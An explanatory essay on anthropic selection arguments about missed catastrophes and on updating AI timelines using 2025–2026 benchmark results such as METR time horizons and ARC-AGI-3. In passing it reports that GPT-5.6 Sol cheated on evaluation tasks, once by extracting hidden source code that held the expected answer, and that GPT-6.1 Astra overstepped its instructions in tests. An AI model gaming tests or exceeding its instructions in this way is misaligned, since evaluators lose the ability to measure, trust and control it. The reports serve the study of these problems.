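A reader of King's argument raised an objection based on Russian roulette. The player has a revolver with one bullet and an unknown number of chambers. Surviving two rounds wins a prize, and stopping after the first wins a smaller one. The objector thought that a player who survives the first round learns nothing about the gun, because the information is useful only to survivors, and all survivors have the same information.

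King replied that the player has at least learned that the gun has more than one chamber. Surviving is also evidence that the gun has many chambers rather than few, since surviving a round is more probable with twelve chambers than with two.

The objection holds for plans. If every round offers the same prize and the first was worth the risk, the next is even more attractive. A player can plan from the start to keep going, and surviving never alters that plan. But surviving does change the player's beliefs, which becomes useful when people had no choice about the first rounds.

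For example, suppose a player is equally likely to have a gun that kills in 1 round out of 6 or one that kills in 5 out of 6. The risk in the first round is 50%, so a player who would accept at most 25% for the prize refuses. Someone then forces the player to take three rounds, and the player survives. The odds now favour the safer gun by 125 to 1, and the risk in a fourth round is about 17%, so the player should accept it. Most people exposed to nuclear weapons or AI resemble this player, because nobody asked them whether to start taking the risk.

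A different reply, made to Nesov, concerns what people want. Suppose 1,024 worlds play Nesov's game and share the same hidden coin. If the gun is loaded, about one world will get ten heads in a row, and if it plays on, nobody anywhere survives. Quitting gives that last world a 25% chance of survival. If the gun is empty, all the worlds are safe, and a policy of quitting after ten heads exposes about one of them to a 75% risk with no benefit. Someone who cares more than three times as much about saving the last inhabited world as about saving one of many should quit.

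This shows that King's test reveals a player's beliefs only if we hold their values fixed. The player who quits still thinks the gun is 50% likely to be loaded, but quits to guard against the worst outcome. The scoring rule in the deadly coin game was meant to keep values from affecting the answers by rewarding only accurate forecasts.

### Disasters that never coincide

Even if selection hides disasters, it might leave a statistical trace. Stuart Armstrong suggested one in *Anthropic signature* (2014). Suppose only a large pandemic during a large recession could destroy civilisation. Survivors will find large pandemics and large recessions in their history, but never at the same time, while small ones will coincide as often as expected by chance. Armstrong therefore proposed looking for types of event that are unrelated when small but anti-correlated when large, meaning that the large ones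 coincide less often than expected by chance.

In the simplest case, a pandemic and a recession each have an even chance of happening in a given period. Survivors are equally likely to have seen a pandemic, a recession or neither, but never both. Among survivors, the correlation between the two is therefore −0.5, although they occur independently. Sandberg simulated disasters of varying sizes and found that the correlation became more negative as the disasters became deadlier. He suggested checking whether mishaps with nuclear weapons were rarer when tension between the superpowers was high.

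Finding that two kinds of disaster have never overlapped would not show that the combination is deadly. If each disaster has an independent 50% chance of occurring in each of ten periods, the probability of no overlap is 0.75 to the power of 10, or about 5.6%. That probability is the same whether an overlap would kill everyone or do little harm, so the record doesn't change the odds that the combination is deadly. A past overlap that people survived would be evidence against the danger.

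The pattern also has everyday explanations. Officers may handle nuclear weapons more carefully during a crisis, which would be an ordinary form of protection. Large disasters are also rare, so there may be too few to measure a correlation. One of Armstrong's readers added that if they were common enough to measure one, the fatal combination could happen soon unless something was protecting us.

### Parts that survival does not test

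Disasters that require several failures raise a further problem, because a clean record may hide the fact that each failure is possible. In a variant of King's game with two coins, the player dies only if both land one in the same round. Each coin is equally likely to be fair or to always land zero, so the chance of death in the first round is 1 in 16.

Suppose the first coin lands on one in the first round and the second coin lands on one in the second round. The player is still alive but now knows that both coins are fair, so the chance of death in the next round has risen to 1 in 4. A survivor who counted only deaths would miss this increase. King accepts the arithmetic but denies that it has anything to do with observers. If two ones opened a box containing a diamond instead of killing the player, the same two rounds would raise the chance of finding the diamond to 1 in 4.

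Now suppose the second coin is hidden. If the visible coin lands one and the player survives, the hidden coin must have landed zero, and the chance that it is fair drops from 1/2 to 1/3. But if the visible coin lands zero, the player survives however the hidden coin lands, so the chance that the hidden coin is fair should not change.

The collider's breakdowns were rounds of this last kind. While the machine was switched off, nobody could learn what its collisions would do. Similarly, a lucky break that stops developers from building an AI system leaves that system untested.

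### Lucky breaks in AI

In 2008 a reader of Yudkowsky's post asked whether the fact that people had not yet built AI more capable than humans implied that such AI would wipe out humanity. The researcher Carl Shulman later replied only "No".

The suspicion arose again during the coronavirus pandemic, when Gwern remarked that a series of supply problems, "from cryptocurrency to Intel's fab failures to coronavirus", seemed to be holding AI back, and that "a more paranoid man than myself" would start to think about anthropic shadows. *Are coincidences clues about missed disasters?* took up the suggestion. Its author had worried that the three events pointed to a disaster we had barely missed, but on reflection was mostly no longer concerned.

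A pandemic was unlikely in any one year, but not over a decade or two. Influenza pandemics had occurred in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. The cryptocurrency boom, which raised the price of the graphics chips used to train AI, may not have been a separate piece of luck. One reader of the post pointed out that people look for stores of value in a crisis, and that gold also reached a record price in the same period. An earlier boom in 2017 did not seem to slow investment in AI. Intel's manufacturing trouble was not surprising after years of delays, and it mattered little for AI because the company was a minor supplier of graphics chips.

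Suppose, generously, that the pandemic had a 1 in 10 chance of happening, and that once it began, the boom and Intel's trouble each had a 1 in 2 chance. The chance of all three was then 1 in 40. Even if a protector would have been certain to cause all three, seeing them happen would raise the probability that one exists only from 1 in a million to about 1 in 25,000.

That calculation also assumes that the breaks were needed. If the pandemic had never happened and chips had stayed cheap, developers might have trained somewhat larger models in 2020 and 2021. They have since trained much larger ones, on better chips, without causing extinction, so the models they didn't train then would very probably not have killed everyone. Without a catastrophe to prevent, a protector had no reason to cause a chip shortage, so the three events are not evidence of a protector.

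*Are coincidences clues about missed disasters?* reached a similar conclusion using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, and she can't remember any earlier waking. Some philosophers think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, and others say 1/3.

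The author treats heads as a disaster that leaves nobody alive on Tuesday, and asks what Beauty should believe on learning that it is Monday. If her probability for heads was 1/3, it rises to 1/2, the ordinary chance of heads, so she has no special reason to fear a disaster. The author prefers this answer. If her probability was 1/2, it rises to 2/3. But this increase comes from there being fewer wakings after heads, as in the doomsday argument, and Beauty would make it without seeing any coincidence. So even on the second view, a shortage of chips doesn't make disaster any more probable.

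If the selection story is right, we should expect our history to be typical of those survivors see. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that if colliders destroyed worlds, most survivors would live in worlds that had never been inclined to build one, and few in worlds where a string of accidents had stopped it. The same holds for AI. Suppose AI would have been lethal by now, one world in 100 never took much interest in it, and one in a million invested heavily but had six lucky breaks. Survivors in the uninterested worlds would outnumber those in the lucky worlds by 10,000 to 1. Most survivors would therefore see a history in which few people had tried to build AI, which is nothing like ours.

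## Can survival in the future make delays more likely now?

The ordinary selection argument can't apply to lethal AI in the 2030s, because it has not killed anyone yet. A few writers argue instead that our survival in the future makes delays to AI more likely now. If they are right, we should expect a delay even before we see any sign of one.

### Karlin's argument

*Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (Karlin, 2025) starts from the strong self-sampling assumption, which applies SSA to observer-moments instead of whole lives. An observer-moment is a brief stretch of one observer's experience, such as your reading of this sentence. Under the assumption, you reason as if your present moment were picked at random from all past, present and future observer-moments in its reference class.

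The next premise is that worlds that survive contain most of these moments. If AI destroys a world in 2030, that world produces no more of them, while a surviving world may go on producing them for billions of years. A surviving civilisation would also remember its past and might simulate it, so a moment like yours could occur inside its reconstruction of the 2020s. Karlin infers that we probably live in the past of a world that survives.

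The other premises are that AI is near, dangerous and hard to make safe, so most worlds that build it soon will not survive. In a world that does survive, something probably stopped AI from being built soon. For this reason, Karlin takes seriously the possibility of a non-fatal setback, or "Rollback", by the early 2030s.

A war between the United States and China over Taiwan could cause a delay, because Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips. Karlin expects one side or the other to blow up the chip factories rather than lose them. The war would also break up the supply chains behind chipmaking and ruin the investors who pay for AI. Karlin guesses the delay would be about five years if the war comes before AI does much to speed up its own development. After that, a delay would require a nuclear exchange, which might set AI back several decades, or a pandemic linked to AI and terrible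 enough to create a worldwide taboo against it.

Much of the essay gives ordinary reasons to fear such a war. In May 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of a US-China war before 2035 at 13%. Karlin thinks the AI race raises the risk because a losing country has a motive to sabotage the leader. An observer on Mars could accept all of this. Karlin's new claim is that the chance is higher still because we are probably in the past of a world that survives.

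### What we should believe if we knew we would survive

One of Miller and Turchin's readers imagines a genie who truthfully tells a prediction market trader that the trader will become immortal. If a war over Taiwan would make immortality more likely, the trader should buy shares that pay out if the war happens. This reasoning doesn't require a theory of observers.

Suppose the genie promises that humanity will survive. In this invented example, the chance of war is 10% whether or not AI is lethal, and if AI is lethal, only a war prevents extinction.

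| Chance that AI is lethal, before the promise | Chance of a war, given survival | Chance that AI is safe, given survival |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 91% |
| 90% | 53% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% | 9% |

In the middle row, AI is lethal in 900 of 1,000 worlds, and a war saves 90 of them. All 100 safe worlds survive, and 10 of those also have a war. Of the 190 surviving worlds, 100 have a war and 100 have safe AI.

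The premise that we will survive also supports a rival conclusion, that AI is safe. War is the more probable explanation for our survival only if it was more probable than safety to begin with. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that AI is safe should mostly conclude that it was never very dangerous. Karlin accepts that the argument would fail if AI turned out to align itself, and rules this out only by assuming that alignment is hard.

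The table also assumes that a war saves a dangerous world permanently. If people build lethal AI after the war anyway, and it kills everyone half the time, the middle row changes to 38% for war and 69% for safe AI. Even this may overstate how much a war helps. Karlin expects a catastrophe of this kind to bring dark, conspiratorial politics, and suspects that the time gained would be wasted. If so, worlds with a rollback are unlikely to have a long future. Karlin also allows that waiting might be more dangerous than building AI quickly, in which case most surviving worlds would be ones that didn't delay.

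### What takes the place of the genie?

Without a genie, Karlin has to rely on the number of observer-moments in surviving worlds. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, a reply to Karlin, objects that the strong self-sampling assumption doesn't support this argument. That assumption can't favour a world for having more observer-moments, and like SSA it leads to the doomsday argument. Karlin's reasoning looks more like SIA, but under SIA the advantage of a long future cancels out once we take into account that we live in the 2020s.

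Simulations could allow future survival to make delays more likely now. Suppose a doomed world contains your present moment once, while a surviving world contains 1,000 copies of it, including simulated ones. Suppose also that the surviving world contains a million times as many moments in total. SIA then favours the surviving world by 1,000 to 1. Strong self-sampling favours the doomed world by 1,000 to 1, because your moment makes up a smaller share of the surviving world's total. Karlin's conclusion needs a great many simulated people who believe they are living in the 2020s. It also needs a rule, such as SIA, that Karlin does not state. Karlin concedes that nobody knows whether simulated people would have experiences.

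If we leave simulations aside, we can check the forecast by counting worlds. If people in all 1,000 worlds in the middle row say beforehand that a war is 53% likely, they will be badly wrong, because a war breaks out in only 100 of those worlds. The 53% figure is right for people looking back from the 190 worlds that survive, but Karlin wants to use it in advance.

Turchin, who is sympathetic to this kind of reasoning, raised a different problem in a comment on Karlin's essay. The war would matter only if far more people lived between it and advanced AI than lived before it. A five-year delay would add far too few people. Turchin thinks it would take about 1,000 years at roughly the present level of civilisation, and suggests endless drone warfare as a possible cause. Small workshops could keep making drones, which would destroy any large data centre or chip factory.

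Rough numbers support this. If 100 billion people have lived for an average of 30 years, the past contains 3 trillion years of human experience. Five more years with 8 billion people add 40 billion, or a little over 1%, while 1,000 years at that population add 8 trillion. The result would be different if the reference class included only people who have thought about advanced AI, since most of them are probably alive now. The forecast of a war would then depend on who belongs to the class, and nobody has a principled way to decide that.

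Another commenter, Ape in the coat, calls the whole idea "literal magic". The commenter argues that few people would believe a psychic power of the soul protects civilisation from extinction, and that Karlin makes the same claim in more respectable words. Turchin answered that life on Earth has survived for 4 billion years, even though the climate nearly froze or overheated permanently several times. But this survival is a selection effect on the past, which requires only that some planets were unlucky.

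Calling Karlin's argument magic is slightly unfair, because evidence for an event doesn't have to cause it. The genie's promise would make a war more probable without starting one. But unlike us, the genie has information about the future. Our being conscious in 2026 is equally certain whether or not there is a war in 2030, so unless simulated copies change the odds, something would have to push events towards survival for the forecast to come true.

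Karlin recommends stoicism, arguing that nobody can escape what the selection guarantees. According to the reply on prediction markets, people should keep working on AI safety in case the argument is wrong, and might want to even if it is right, because a world where safety research succeeds is much better than one that a nuclear war saves from AI.

### Quantum immortality and the digit of pi

Miller and Turchin's argument starts from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, not from the size of future populations. According to this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* applies this to Schrödinger's cat, which survives in one branch and dies in another. Quantum immortality is the claim that the cat will always find itself alive, since it experiences nothing in the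 branches where it is dead.

Miller and Turchin both think this claim is probably true. Miller devised a puzzle to show how strange its consequences are. Before going to sleep, you guess the tenth digit of pi. During the night, a quantum process tosses seven coins. You survive if your guess was right or if all seven coins land heads, and otherwise someone kills you in your sleep. If you are sure of waking up, should you expect to have survived because your guess was right or because the coins all landed heads?

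| Way of reasoning | Chance that the guess is right | Chance of seven heads |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary estimate in the evening | 10% | 0.8% |
| Counting survivors in the morning | 93.4% | 7.3% |
| Following one person who is certain to survive | 10% | 90.1% |

For the second row, imagine that 1,280 people try this. Of these, 128 guess right and live. The other 1,152 guess wrong, but nine of them get seven heads and live too. So 128 of the 137 survivors guessed right, and anyone who wakes up should be 93.4% sure that they did. This isn't odd in the morning, but if you already know in the evening that you will wake up, it seems that you should be 93.4% sure of your guess then, and you would have learned a digit of pi without calculating it.

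The third row is meant to avoid this. The digit is the same in every branch, so if you guessed wrong, you guessed wrong in all of them. You then survive only in the branches with seven heads. Since your guess has a 90% chance of being wrong, you should expect to see seven heads.

In the case of AI, the digit stands for whether AI is dangerous, and the coins stand for luck that differs between branches. Miller imagines someone who thinks there is a 10% chance they are wrong about the danger and a 1 in 128 chance that extreme luck saves humanity. This person should conclude that AI is probably safe if they reason as in the second row, but should expect luck if they reason as in the third. Miller and Turchin suggest that the luck might already be visible, for example as a growing risk of war over Taiwan. They call this a "future anthropic shadow", but admit that they have not shown how survival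 could affect what happens before it.

### Who is it that survives?

Turchin traces the difference between the two rows to two views of personal identity. On the state-based view, any mind in the same state as yours counts as you, wherever it came from, while on the path-based view only a continuation of your own history counts as you.

Neither the state-based view nor the path-based view predicts a delay that saves civilisation. In *Quantum Immortality and AI Risk* (2025), Turchin writes that the state-based view gives more weight to worlds with no AI risk at all, because most of the minds that think they are you live there, which is the rival conclusion again. The path-based view predicts only your own survival. If an AI catastrophe has begun, you might survive in the ruins with a few others, or as a hostage whom the AI keeps for experiments.

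A reader of the earlier essay pointed out that path-based immortality would take effect only at the moment of death. The seven coins would land as they usually do, and then the killing would somehow fail. If so, the third row is wrong about the coins, and immortality doesn't give anyone a reason to expect a war years before the AI that would otherwise have killed them.

Turchin suggests fixing this by sampling whole histories instead of moments, with more weight on histories that contain more observers. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, this means Beauty should give tails a probability of 2/3 even after learning that it is Monday. But the researchers could wait until Monday evening to toss the coin. Beauty would then give a 2/3 probability to a fair coin landing tails before it is tossed. Over 300 experiments, she would expect 200 tails, but the coin would give about 150.

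People also disagree about whether many worlds would make anyone immortal. Turchin thinks it follows directly, since some branch will always contain a survivor. King (2023), in *Anthropically Blind*, regards it as a separate and improbable hypothesis, a kind of anthropic angel. Physicists give branches different weights, which match the ordinary probabilities of their outcomes, and the weight of the surviving branches shrinks with every danger. *The map of quantum big world immortality* mentions a similar objection from Jacques Mallah. In *Looking for answers about quantum immortality*, a commenter adds that most of the weight of your moments lies within a normal human lifespan, so you should expect to find yourself there.

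King's strongest point is that assuming you will survive produces bad forecasts. Surprisal measures how badly a forecast failed, and is −log₂ of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. In Miller's puzzle you have an 89% chance of dying. If you die, a forecaster who gave death that probability scores 0.17 bits, one who gave it 0.1% scores about 10 bits, and one who was certain you would survive scores infinity. A believer may reply that they won't be there to find out, but other people will be, and anyone who cares about them has a reason to get the forecast right. Turchin accepts a related criticism, that advising people to gamble their lives on quantum events is bad policy because most branches would soon lose the people who took the advice.

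### Can you bet that the risk is small?

Miller and Turchin also ask whether people who expect to survive can bet that the risk from AI is small. Such a bet can make sense, but not because of immortality. Suppose that, before going to sleep in Miller's puzzle, you buy a contract that pays a dollar if your guess was right, and you pay for it in the morning. A fair price is about 93 cents, whether or not you believe in quantum immortality, because you only pay if you are alive.

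*Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* derives the general rule that if extinction cancels a bet, the fair price is the probability of the event given that extinction does not happen first. For example, the fair price of a contract that pays a dollar if a die shows four or more is 50 cents. If a roll of one cancels the bet, the fair price rises to 60 cents, although the probability of rolling four or more is still 50%.

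The effect was small for AI. The author guessed that AI had a 3% chance of causing extinction by the end of 2025, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut this to 0.2%. On these guesses, the fair price of a contract on an invasion would rise from 9 cents to about 9.27 cents. The effect would be larger if extinction were more likely to happen before the bettor had to settle.

A person can therefore pay 93 cents for the contract on pi while believing that the guess has a 10% chance of being right. Similarly, you can't tell much about how likely someone thinks extinction is from their willingness to bet against it. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction needs to know the probability of extinction rather than the price of a bet on it.

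### What has happened since

Karlin's view predicts a rollback by the early 2030s and increasingly strange events as advanced AI approaches. Under quantum immortality, alignment may prove easy, AI may stop improving, or accidents may hold it back, depending on the version. An ordinary forecaster could also expect any of these, but not because people need to survive.

Karlin thinks that Taiwan's place in the chip industry may be an early sign. The island had no special advantage over Japan, South Korea, Hong Kong or Singapore. In 1968 Morris Chang, who later founded the chipmaker TSMC, brought a Texas Instruments colleague to Taiwan, and the visit went badly. Texas Instruments opened a plant there the next year only because Taiwan's economy minister came to see its value. But the industry could easily have ended up in another place that looks ominous today, since South Korea borders a hostile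 nuclear power and Hong Kong is now part of China.

Neither kind of rollback had happened by December 2026. In May 2025 traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave a 12% chance that China would invade Taiwan that year, and it did not. These outcomes are only slight evidence against Karlin. If Karlin's view gave a 15% chance of a rollback by the end of 2026 and ordinary forecasting gave 3%, the absence of one favours ordinary forecasting by 97 to 85, or about 1.14 to 1.

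The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are weak evidence for Karlin's view, because they lasted weeks or months and the companies chose them for ordinary reasons. The year's events also gave little support to the idea that AI would stop improving or that alignment would be easy. Models kept getting more capable, and OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after it overstepped its instructions in tests. None of this counts against the path-based version of quantum immortality, which predicts only that each believer will escape at the last moment, so forecasters can't check it before then.

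## What do slowdowns and surprises say about AI timelines?

The selection arguments give no good reason to treat a stall in AI progress differently from other evidence. If we treat it as ordinary evidence, it mainly affects AI timelines. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a given capability level, such as a 30% chance of powerful AI by 2030 and a 70% chance that it comes later or never.

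### When scores stop rising

In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI is on a fast trend and a 60% chance that it is on a slow one. Powerful AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 on the fast trend and a 10% chance on the slow one, which makes 30% overall. The best score on the forecaster's preferred test then stays flat for six months. Six months with no measured gain have a 0.1 chance on the fast trend and a 0.3 chance on the slow one, so

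P(fast trend) = (0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 18%

The chance of powerful AI by 2030 falls from 30% to 19%.

This assumes that the test could have shown a gain. A test reaches its ceiling when the best models solve nearly everything in it, and after that even a much better model scores about the same. If there is a 50% chance that the test is at its ceiling, the probability of the fast trend falls only to 36%.

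| Chance that the test is at its ceiling | Chance of flat scores on the fast trend | Chance on the slow trend | Fast trend afterwards | Powerful AI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.30 | 18% | 19% |
| 50% on either trend | 0.55 | 0.65 | 36% | 28% |
| Certain | 1 | 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 70% on the fast trend, 30% on the slow one | 0.73 | 0.51 | 49% | 34% |

The last row is probably more realistic than the second, because models reach a test's ceiling sooner when progress is fast. In that row, flat scores raise the probability of the fast trend. The forecaster can estimate these figures by looking at which tasks the best models still fail, or by adding harder tasks.

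### Tests at their ceiling

This happened in 2026 to the best-known measure of AI progress, METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates the time each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that gives a model's chance of success at each task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%.

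To locate the crossing, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 were eight hours or longer, and METR noted in March 2026 that none was over 30 hours. METR later added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The readings had become hard to interpret even below that limit. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at about 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the figure was a statistical artifact. At a success rate of 80% instead of 50%, the same model was on the old trend or slightly below it, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an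 AI acceleration?*

In June, METR (2026) got three very different time horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR scored cheating. The model cheated on some tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.

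On the first reading, Sol was roughly level with Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* observed. That could be mistaken for a stall in AI progress, while the second reading would be an enormous leap. METR considered none of the three readings robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

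On 20 November, METR published results from a set with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months. The crowding of results near 16 hours was therefore not a plateau.

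The new report also suggests that the fast trend is limited to work a computer can check, while a good deal of research can't be checked that way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

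### Why forecast dates move so much

Suppose the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026. To reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, it would have to grow by a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings. It would get there in July 2028 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in early 2030 if each takes seven months, METR's earlier estimate.

An error in the starting point matters much less. If the true horizon in November was 20 hours, the first date moves back by one doubling time, to about November 2028. A stall should therefore change a forecast much only if it is evidence about the rate of progress.

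A horizon of 2,000 hours also doesn't correspond to any definite level of danger or usefulness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they don't know what horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

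Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts are a good test of such updates because he revises them often and in public. He is a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. After talk of a slowdown around GPT-5 that summer, he and his co-authors moved their dates back. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that they now expected AI to write code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027. Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario".

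By April he had reversed direction, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as AI so good that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. The group's timelines shortened slightly again in August.

Forecasters on Metaculus moved the other way, and by July 2026 their median date for a first general AI system had slipped to October 2032. Kokotajlo was forecasting a different milestone, so the dates can differ without contradiction, but the two groups drew opposite conclusions from much the same year of events.

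Measured progress was steadier than either set of forecasts. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026. That increase is close to the rate of about 15 points a year that Epoch had measured since 2024.

A steady rise counts against people who expected progress to fade after GPT-5, but it does not favour Kokotajlo over others who expected the trend to continue. A forecaster who lengthened their timeline in autumn 2025 because of a slowdown should have been undoing that change by the following spring, and Kokotajlo's April revision fits this. His longer forecast may still have been reasonable when he made it, since a reasonable response to weak evidence will often turn out to be in the wrong direction.

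Most other forecasters also expected slower progress than occurred. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well. The forecasts covered only one 18-month period and were not independent, so they are weaker evidence about who will be right in the next one.

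### Surprises in the other direction

The most dramatic jump of 2026 came on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March, it put the best AI score at about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the puzzles to a model and carries out its actions.

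Suppose such a jump has a 30% chance on the fast trend and a 10% chance on the slow one. Seeing it would raise the probability of the fast trend from 40% to 67%. But developers also work on the weaknesses that a prominent new test reveals. If there is an even chance that this work alone makes a jump 60% likely on either trend, seeing the jump raises the probability of the fast trend only to 46%.

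The harness also affects the score. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that included features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's memory of earlier steps. The model was the same, so the 37-point difference can't be a gain in its underlying ability over time. The Epoch index, which covers many benchmarks, shows no comparable break in September. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that models can now do something they could not do in March, but weaker evidence that the overall trend has changed.

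A less visible surprise changed the forecasters' views far more. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after examining the company's internal data for eleven weeks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research.

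Doubling an AI company's overall pace of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of its researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on better methods and on the computing power used in training. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Better methods need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods. Cotra puts the required speed-up in labour at four to nine times, after allowing for uncertainty. Easy ideas also run out sooner when people work faster, so the required speed-up today might be about ten times.

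The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates METR's findings into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model had given a less than 4% chance of so large an acceleration by November. When the project kept only the runs of the model that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

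When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moved later. They all now think the milestone will probably come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of coming before 2029.

Discarding the runs that do not fit applies Bayes' rule within a model, but an event that the model gave a 4% chance also casts doubt on the model itself. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in that model and 10% confident in an alternative that gave the event a 40% chance. After the event, the alternative is 53% likely. If nobody has worked out the alternative in detail, the forecaster should widen the range of dates as well as move it earlier. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model but could not reach strong conclusions.

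Outsiders have to take the report's central judgement largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the index behind this judgement covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Readers can't settle this disagreement without the redacted data.

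In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the new forecasts are moving in the right direction, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks people should have updated months earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks before. Someone who already believed that figure should have updated only modestly in November.

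### What makes an update sound

Surprises are easier to judge when people have written down what they expected. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* she conceded she had been too cautious. The November figure of a working week is close to her 80th percentile, though it comes from a different set of tasks. Progress that year was faster than she expected but within the range she had considered possible, which is a reason to shorten a timeline somewhat but not to discard the forecast.

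We can test predictions of a slowdown the same way. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, plotted three possible paths: doublings every seven months, doublings every 3.5 months, and a slowdown back to seven-month doublings by the end of the year. The November figure of 3.6 months is close to the 3.5-month path and counts against the slowdown. If the post had given no date for the slowdown, the November figure would have been very little evidence for or against it.

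Forecasters can also say in advance how the evidence will affect their confidence. The AI Futures Project said it would probably become slightly more confident if the data for 2026 shortened its timelines or left them unchanged, but might become less confident if the data lengthened them. Later dates are harder to predict precisely, partly because growth in computing power and staff is likely to slow by then.

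A single measure can mislead even when it is nowhere near its ceiling. In late 2026 OpenAI published how well each of its models predicts text after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this figure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Someone who tracked only this figure would have seen a long stall, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is a measurement artifact, which would be another reason not to rely on this measure alone.

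Using several measures of AI progress helps only if they can be wrong independently of each other. Todd notes that METR's time horizons and Anthropic's internal index tend to move together, perhaps because both rely heavily on programming tasks. A rise in both is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to two. Records of real work inside companies are a better check, and they show much lower ability. Naam calculates that AI completes 80% of research tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's chart imply tasks 33 to 41 times as long.

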